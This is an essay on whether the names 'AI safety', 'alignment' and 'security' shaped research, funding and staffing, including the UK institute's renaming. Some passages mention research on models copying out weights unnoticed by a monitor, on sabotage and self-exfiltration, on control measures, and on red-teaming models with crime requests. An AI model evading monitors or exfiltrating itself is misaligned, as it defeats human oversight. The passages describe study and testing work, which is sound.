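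Critics expected a larger change. eWeek, a technology news site, called the new focus a significant departure from 2023, when the government had wanted the institute to explore every kind of risk, including social harms. AI Now (2025), an American research institute that often criticises AI companies, pointed to the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and expected the government to shift its focus to using advanced AI in defence and national security.

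### The programme under both names

Readers can check these predictions against the institute's job advertisements and research plans. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for people to lead teams on cyber misuse, loss of control and safeguards. *Our Research Agenda* describes the AI Security Institute's programme after the renaming. techUK (2025), a British trade association, discussed that programme on 6 May, less than three months after Kyle's speech, so the institute had probably planned much of it under the old name.

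| Subject | Under "Safety" | Under "Security" |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Wanted a team leader to test models' abilities, including the help they give novices | More than 80 automated tests, plus probing by human experts |
| Chemistry and biology | No leadership post among the January 2024 vacancies | A "dual-use science" team, whose work the research agenda does not describe in detail |
| Crime | No leadership post among the vacancies | A new criminal misuse team |
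| Effects on society | Social harms were part of the 2023 remit | Teams on human influence and, from 2025, societal resilience; no focus on bias or free speech |
| Loss of control | Wanted a team leader to study self-replication and self-improvement | Teams on autonomous systems, control and alignment |

The comparison is imperfect because a list of vacancies leaves out teams that already had a leader, probably including chemical and biological testing. In his letter, Kyle referred to a clear rise in the AI abilities most relevant to national security over the previous 18 months, almost all of them before the renaming.

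Criminal misuse is the clearest addition. The new team put together requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, and reworded them to make a large set. It sent these to various models and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The early tests used single text questions and measured only whether a model would comply. The team planned further studies on whether the answers would help a criminal more than an internet search would.

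Research on AI's social effects grew even though Kyle had ruled out work on bias. The human influence team runs experiments on persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. The societal resilience team was to track people's overreliance on AI, threats to jobs, and instability caused by interactions among many AI agents. In 2020, Critch and Krueger had wanted more people to study something close to that last subject.

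The research on loss of control is the hardest to reconcile with a narrow reading of "security". In its 2024 advert, the institute sought someone to study whether models could copy themselves, and by 2025 it had a set of 50 tasks for measuring this. In one task, a model has to finish a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without a second model noticing.

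The name "security" fits control research rather well. The control team assumes that a model may try to do harm, and looks for ways to stop it by monitoring it and limiting its access, much as a company guards against a dishonest employee. The team hoped to borrow methods from traditional security.

The alignment team wants to build models that would not attempt harm in the first place, and it began by working on honesty in systems that may eventually far exceed human ability. One of its methods is to look for proofs that a system must have some desirable property if its training has settled into a stable state. The team applies this to Irving's method of debate between two AI systems, in which a dishonest debater can sometimes construct an argument so complicated that an honest one would need exponentially longer to find the flaw. The institute was funding this theoretical work under a programme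 that ministers presented as protection against criminals.

The AI Security Institute also kept hiring for this work. Soon after the renaming, it advertised jobs in its safeguards, control and alignment teams. In a later advert on Built In, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, it sought someone to look for models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of a laboratory, and to investigate whether models are "incorrigible". MIRI had announced its paper on corrigibility as Friendly AI research 11 years earlier, in 2014.

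AI Now's prediction is harder to assess, because the AI Security Institute keeps some of its methods and objectives secret. Its published work is mostly about harm that AI might do, with little about how the armed forces might use AI. In May and June 2026, for example, it published work on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and whether they say they are machines when asked.

### Money and staff

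The institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to CAIF (2026), a foundation that supports research on cooperation among AI systems and hired one of the institute's strategists. The government gave the institute an extra £120 million in October 2026, CNA reported in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

The new name may have helped to get this money. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes the chancellor, John Healey, describing national security as the first duty of any government, and an AI Security Institute is easier to fund on that ground than an AI Safety Institute. Rip and Voß described the same pattern in other sciences. But Healey had a more urgent reason, because advanced models had recently broken into the systems of several organisations, including governments, during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's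 *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The same budget set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. After such break-ins, a chancellor would probably have funded the institute whatever it was called.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after replacing "safety" with "security" in its name, the institute launched a research fund called the Alignment Project. This is evidence that the institute did not limit its work to crime and national defence when it changed its name.

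The fund began with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI, which had dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, gave £5.6 million of this. Other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, whose governments had kept the word "safety" while supporting the same research as Britain's AI Security Institute.

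The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. FLI's 2015 programme had attracted fewer than half as many applications, and most of its grants were much smaller.

Officials described the fund's purpose in the language of security. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals. One is to prevent AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even if they try to, and the other is to design systems that do not try. These goals closely match what researchers already called control and alignment. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers presented alignment as crucial to the security of advanced AI. Officials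 thus extended the meaning of "security" to cover research that was already under way, though the fund kept the name that researchers used.

The AI Security Institute has not published what share of applicants or winners were new to the field, but it certainly wanted newcomers. Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people from many fields who "may have never considered this topic before", and the institute listed its research questions separately for each discipline. The large number of institutions suggests that the call reached well beyond the usual alignment researchers, although a researcher at an ordinary university may have studied alignment for years.

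The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range of its grants. In one, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio had already signed FLI's letter in 2015 and is on the fund's advisory board. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They will study, among other things, what happens when a system's designers can choose what it remembers and forgets.

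Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make training more predictable. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, can settle on any of many solutions, and nobody can predict which. Silverstein had already helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays for testing it on larger models and finding out whether it can steer training toward aligned solutions. Like Platzer's 2015 project, this one continues earlier work and applies it to a new problem.

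The fund created at least one new team. Arcadia Impact, a British organisation that had already worked with the institute, promised in its application to hire researchers who would work with the institute's alignment team, and began recruiting once it had the money.

Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, later explained the reasons for the fund in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought the world had never treated alignment as a problem worthy of the best researchers from other fields, and that such people might make quick progress because so little had been tried. He said recruiting them had become easier because everyone was getting more worried, and did not mention the name of the institute or the fund as a reason.

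In June 2026 Irving and members of the alignment team announced that they were leaving to found a nonprofit, first called Sequent and soon renamed Resolution. They wanted a larger organisation that would combine several kinds of theory and automate much of the research, and hoped to raise $100–150 million initially. They explained at length why they had not joined an AI company, but did not complain about working for a security institute. The government had promised a second round of grants for that summer, but the AI Security Institute now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. One obvious possible reason is that the people who ran the first round have left, though the institute gives none.

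### The American change

Lutnick's reasons were more openly political. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He treated national security, Kyle's reason for a new name, as an excuse that the previous administration had abused.

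Lutnick nevertheless kept much of the security work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and he added foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The renamed institute stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. Focusing on "demonstrable" risks could exclude risks such as losing control of AI systems that do not exist yet, because nobody can demonstrate them.

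Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was glad that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a sign of a deeper shift away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and global competition.

The order of events suggests that the change of administration was the main cause. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. The institute was renamed about four months later. Its published evaluations also changed in line with the mandate. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation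 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones and more inclined to repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Lutnick's instructions could have led to that study whatever the centre was called.

The administration also limited the British institute's access to models, which mattered far more to the institute than whether its name contained "safety" or "security". It blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest models, and the institute resumed this work only in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the resumption followed talks with the developers and the American government.

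### Names imposed from outside

Britain is the cleaner comparison because the same government and minister were in office before and after the renaming. After officials dropped "safety" from the institute's name, its research on loss of control grew. The institute already had teams, contacts with AI companies and a list of problems to work on, and Kyle did not want to stop most of this work. He meant the new name for voters, allies and other ministers, who were unlikely to read the institute's technical research.

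The government's change from "safety" to "security" is therefore a poor guide to the names that researchers chose for themselves. A minister can create a criminal misuse team on the day he announces a new name, and readers may then credit the name with what the order did. Yudkowsky and Critch could not order such changes. The names they proposed could affect research only by catching on with other people and by attracting or discouraging those who had not yet decided what to study.

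The institute's staff had already made that decision, and less than two years passed between Kyle's speech and the end of 2026. If the phrase "AI security" changes what researchers do, the effect should appear later, among students who first learn about the subject under that name. People who applied to the institute for a grant in 2025 still saw the subject called "alignment".

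## What counts of papers, people and money show

If a new name brought people into the field, more people should have joined after it came into use than would have joined without it. Counts covering the whole field are the obvious evidence to check, but two kinds of paper count are easy to confuse, and either can rise without the other. Searching for a phrase such as "AI safety" measures how far the name has spread, while sorting papers by content measures how much research people are doing, whatever they call it.

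### Counting the names

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) counts publications in Scopus, an academic database, that have "AI Safety" or "safe AI" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. It lists one publication from 1995, none from the next 15 years, and one to three a year from 2011 to 2016. The number then rose from 10 in 2017 to 198 in 2024. The paper includes only the 608 most cited publications, so these figures may leave out many recent papers that had not had time to collect citations.

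Papers using the phrase "AI safety" began to multiply the year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which fits the account of how the name spread. But the count can also rise when an engineer who would have called their work "robust machine learning" in 2014 calls the same kind of work "AI safety" in 2018.

The search also misses people who do the work but avoid the phrase. Roman Yampolskiy, who had proposed "AI safety engineering" in 2011, wrote 25 of the 608 publications, and his university, Louisville, tied with Oxford for first place. Carnegie Mellon University had 17. *AI safety*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, used a far broader definition and put Carnegie Mellon first, with 646 articles between 2019 and 2024. Most of the difference must come from researchers whose work ETO considered relevant to safety but who had used neither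 phrase.

The available figures for "Friendly AI" are worse. Timelines Wiki lists the number of Google Scholar results for several names, as of May 2021. "Friendly artificial intelligence" has 463 results for 1980, two decades before Yudkowsky used the term. The compilers apparently searched without quotation marks, so any paper containing the three words would count. Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017 that talk of "Friendly" AI had been going out of style among his colleagues, yet results for the phrase rose by 74% between 2014 and 2019, nearly as much as results for "artificial intelligence safety", which rose by 77%. Both increases probably reflect little more than growth in writing about AI. Neither the Scopus search nor the Google Scholar table covers "existential safety".

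"Alignment" is the hardest name to count because many other fields use the word. Biologists align DNA sequences, for example, and engineers align images. Language Log compared the number of search hits for "alignment" in academic writing with the number for "results", an ordinary word that served as a rough measure of how much was written in total.

| Period | "Alignment" | "Results" | "Alignment" per "results" |
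|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 0.1 |
| 1990–1994 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 0.6 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 1.6 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 1.0 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 0.5 |

By this measure, "alignment" became much more common in the decades before AI researchers adopted it, then lost two-thirds of its relative frequency in the decade after. The drop is not evidence that AI researchers abandoned the word, because their papers are too small a part of the total to noticeably affect the figures, and a search engine's estimates of such large numbers are unreliable.

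A narrower phrase gives a more sensible result. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers started publishing on the subject in earnest around 2015, just after Russell's essay for Edge. But in 2000 Russell and Ng had already published a paper on inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, using different terms. A review organised around a name can easily mistake the year the name caught on for the year the research began.

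### Counting the research

To map the field by content, Jan Kirchner and colleagues gathered alignment research from several media for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) and had a computer sort the texts into five groups by similarity. They found that output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400, with several subfields developing in parallel. The way they collected the texts also made the number of preprints appear to fall when it had not, which shows that such curves can mislead.

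Language models have since made it practical to classify every paper at a conference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on Less Wrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three largest machine-learning conferences since 2019. A model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as being about the safety of advanced AI, a neighbouring subject such as fairness, or neither. The table compares the results with those of the Scopus search.

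| Year | Scopus publications using "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | – | – |
| 2018 | 19 | – | – |
| 2019 | 31 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 38 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 47 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 45 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 86 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 198 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 120 (to June) | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | – | 999 (two conferences) | 8.3% |

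Between 2020 and 2024, publications using the name increased fivefold, and safety papers at the conferences increased fourteenfold. These counts suggest that the research grew faster than the use of its name, whereas we would expect the opposite if authors were mostly relabelling their work. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different publications and the Scopus figures probably miss recent ones.

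A larger classification gives a similar curve. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences to test whether safety research overlooks harm to Black people. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook them in 2025. If authors had simply relabelled ethics research as safety research, the share of ethics papers should have fallen. Its stability doesn't rule out relabelling in the rest of machine learning.

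These curves resemble each other partly because both projects used DeepSeek models and similar definitions. Silva checked the labels with a second model from another family, which agreed 98% of the time about whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. When the two models disagreed on any label, a human reader sided with the DeepSeek model 73% of the time.

The definition of a safety paper affects the counts much more than the choice of model. *Brainrot* (2026) used keywords and found over 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025, about 12% of the total and nearly double the share in the stricter counts. For 2022, it put the share at 9%, compared with 1% in the stricter count. Roytburg and Miller started from 114 safety keywords and included papers on robustness and explainability, most of which Silva placed in a separate class. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses an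 even broader definition. It estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, only about 2% of all AI research, and that safety research grew 312% over the period.

ETO acknowledges that no authoritative definition of AI safety exists and that its model makes mistakes. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the model learned from rough rules, some based on keywords, which had to be right at least 74% of the time. When the group published an earlier count in 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that the meaning of "AI safety" had recently expanded beyond existential risk. The Georgetown researchers had adopted the broader meaning, so their count was not limited to research on existential risk.

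Broad definitions can also bring older work into a field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for subfields such as interpretability, fairness and safe exploration, and adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results were relevant. They reported strong growth since 2015, driven mainly by interpretability. But the journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, all older techniques. Many of the researchers probably didn't think of their work as AI safety.

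*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), another review, dates the growth from 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning was part of the cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also appeared in 2016, but it was a response to deep learning, so the timing does little to separate the effect of the name from that of the technology.

### What the new papers are about

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject in the Less Wrong classification, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) together account for another 1,041. Agent foundations, the mathematical research for which MIRI adopted the word "alignment", accounts for 27.

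Silva found that only 28 of 2,182 papers were about control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk, the subjects most directly connected with the catastrophes that many people in the field fear. The number is low partly because researchers on these subjects often prefer reports and online forums to conferences. A paper on interpretability may also help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one. Still, most of the research now published at these conferences as AI safety could interest someone who has never worried about extinction.

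People who entered the field later also see its history differently. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four influential papers that it treats as having defined technical alignment. All four are about language assistants or training with human feedback, and the earliest is from 2017. MIRI's 2014 agenda is not among them, although the name was adopted for that earlier research.

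Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also shows how a subject can grow until it no longer belongs to the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions and funding, counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It attributes the increase to the method becoming standard practice in machine learning. A search for "RLHF" would therefore include many people who were trying to improve a product, and a search for "alignment" would miss people who used the method but not the word.

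The people who write safety papers have changed as well. The Less Wrong classification checked each paper's affiliations and acknowledgments for links to listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, but only 150 of 954 from 2026 did. The search probably missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the difference. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that safety and reliability made up about 20% of generative AI research by a group of companies between 2020 and March 2025, compared with 14% at universities.

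Most of the growth therefore came from outside the founders' circle and the institutions it built, among the people a more respectable name was supposed to attract. But a classifier that sorts papers by content cannot show whether the name attracted these people, or even whether they would accept it for their work. A doctoral student who studied how language models store facts could be counted without ever having considered the work safety research.

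### How much growth to expect anyway

A growing field usually attracts more people each year, whether or not it changes its name. In an invented example, 20 people enter a field in one year, 30 in the next and 45 in the third, and then the field changes its name. The number of entrants has grown by half each year, so about 68 (45 × 1.5) would be expected in the fourth year even without a new name. If 80 arrive, that is 35 more than the year before, but only the 12 above the trend could be due to the name. If 60 arrive, that is more than in any earlier year but still below the trend.

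The prediction depends on the kind of growth assumed. A straight line fitted to the same three numbers predicts about 57 entrants, so 60 would count as a small success for the name. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found that an exponential curve fitted its data on technical researchers best, while a straight line fitted its data on policy and other non-technical work well.

The same calculation can be applied to the conference papers. Safety papers slightly more than doubled, from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023. At that growth rate, there would have been about 213 in 2024, but the conferences accepted 370. The excess of roughly 157 papers is the largest in the series, and no new name explains it. "Alignment" was ten years old by then and *Concrete Problems* was eight. "AI notkilleveryoneism" was new, but academics hardly used it. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which appeared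 in late 2022 and gave researchers both a reason to study language models and a growing number of models to study. If somebody had launched a successful new name in 2023, this method would have wrongly attributed most of those extra papers to it.

The years that matter most for "alignment" and "AI safety" are harder to examine, because the conference series starts in 2019 and the Scopus figures for 2014 to 2016 are two, three and two, too few to show a trend. We can conclude only that the names did not produce a quick surge at the leading conferences. In 2019, almost five years after MIRI adopted "alignment" and three after *Concrete Problems*, nine safety papers were accepted out of 2,701.

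### Full-time researchers

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety come mainly from one series of posts. The first, from 2022, gave about 300 full-time technical workers and 100 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The 2025 update raised these to about 600 and 500. Its author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each.

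Readers disputed many of the guesses. Commenters on the 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety*, objected that some institutes had far fewer safety researchers than listed, and the author cut his figure for one organisation from ten to four. A reader of the update noticed that one organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. Others thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. It is especially unclear how to count employees who work on safety only some of the time.

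The estimates for earlier years are much weaker, and those are the ones needed to judge the names of 2014 to 2016. The update assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of safety staff. It lists 30 for DeepMind, for example, in every year since 2010. The resulting curve therefore reflects when organisations were founded and is very little help in dating when researchers joined them. The method produces about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who was around at the time recalled at most 30. For 2016 the update gives more than 100 technical researchers, whereas the 2022 post gave fewer than 50.

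One count in the update does involve a name. In 2022, 45 researchers listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 more than 300 did. Adding a label to a profile takes a few seconds, so many of them may have been doing the same work before. But listing it shows that they were willing to let colleagues see the label, and the Singularity Institute had hoped a better name would provide that sort of comfort.

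### Funding by year

The funding history of the first years of the new names is largely that of one donor, Open Philanthropy. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, its grants to technical safety research totaled $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. A single $30 million grant to OpenAI accounts for most of the 2017 figure and most of that year's increase.

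The history also adds up individual grants from all the donors it could identify, leaving out pledges and general totals to avoid counting money twice. These grants came to about $128 million for 2014 to 2019, $242 million for 2022 and 2023, and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. The total of $764 million leaves only about $59 million for 2020 and 2021 together, which is less than Open Philanthropy alone gave in 2021 by the other method. The list must therefore be missing a good deal, and a rise from one period to the next may partly reflect better records.

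Governments have provided much of the recent money, including $159 million from Britain's AI institute, $74 million from ARIA (a British agency that funds high-risk research), and smaller amounts from Canada, the United States and Australia. Venture capitalists also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Spending on AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, with most of the increase in the last two years.

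Funding and the number of papers grew at different times. Open Philanthropy's largest increases came between 2015 and 2017, when the conferences were still publishing almost nothing on safety, and its funding peaked three years before the number of papers rose sharply. The history could attribute only about $1 million in grants to interpretability, now the most popular subject. Of the roughly 2,300 conference papers in the Less Wrong classification, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy. The early money cannot have paid directly for most of the work that followed, and the name alone cannot have inspired it. The money may have helped indirectly, by paying for training programmes and for research that later authors built on.

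Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reorganised into 13 funds open to other donors. Any change in its grants from 2026 will be hard to attribute to the new name, because the reorganisation happened at the same time.

### What researchers had heard of

Surveys can include people who never joined the field, whom counts of papers and staff leave out. In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some of them read a passage from Russell's 2014 essay about a machine that pushes neglected variables to extreme values. The passage uses the word "aligned" once but does not name a field. About 39% of those readers thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in AI. The figure was 58% in a larger survey in the summer of 2022 and 54% in 2023.

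Researchers thus took Russell's problem more seriously in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, than in 2016. The release seems not to have strengthened this change, even though the expected time until AI reached human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to Timelines Wiki. Support for more safety research also grew, from about half of respondents in 2016 to about 70% in both later surveys. Most invited researchers did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

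Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and asked more directly about the names. About three-quarters had heard of "AI safety" in some form, but only about two in five had heard of "AI alignment". More than seven years after MIRI adopted the word, most of these researchers did not know it, so it could not have attracted or repelled them. More of them knew "AI safety", but that does not mean they would choose to work under that name.

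The interviews also seem to have affected the participants. When Gates and a colleague contacted them about half a year later, roughly half said the conversation had lastingly changed their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and people may exaggerate such effects to please an interviewer. But the participants had heard a full argument and had a chance to object to it, which is more likely to change someone's mind than a new name for the field.

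A newer survey suggests that people can share the field's concerns without knowing its vocabulary. Severin Field reported in 2025 that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried, which may be because learning the concepts made people worry or because people who were already worried sought them out.

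### Changing only the name

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by giving people the same information under randomly chosen names. In 2011 Jonathan Schuldt and colleagues asked Americans whether they thought "global warming" or "climate change" was happening. Among Republicans, 44% said yes to the first wording and 60% to the second. The two phrases don't mean quite the same thing, since a cold winter seems to contradict "global warming" more than "climate change", but the gap in answers shows that a name can affect whether people accept a problem as real.

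Markus Langer and colleagues tried something similar with AI in 2022. They described the same decision-making systems to members of the public using different terms, such as "algorithms", "computer programs" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how they judged it, including how much they trusted it. Researchers know much more about these systems and may be less influenced by a label, but the complaints about "Singularity" in 2012 suggest that labels affect them too.

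Neither experiment tested whether a field's name affects who joins it. The participants gave opinions about the climate or a piece of software, and none had to choose a research topic, apply for a job or explain their work to a supervisor. A funder could test this cheaply by sending the same call for proposals to similar university departments, choosing at random whether each call said "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "AI security", and comparing who applied and what they proposed. The Alignment Project used one name for everybody, so nobody can tell how many of its applicants would have applied under another.
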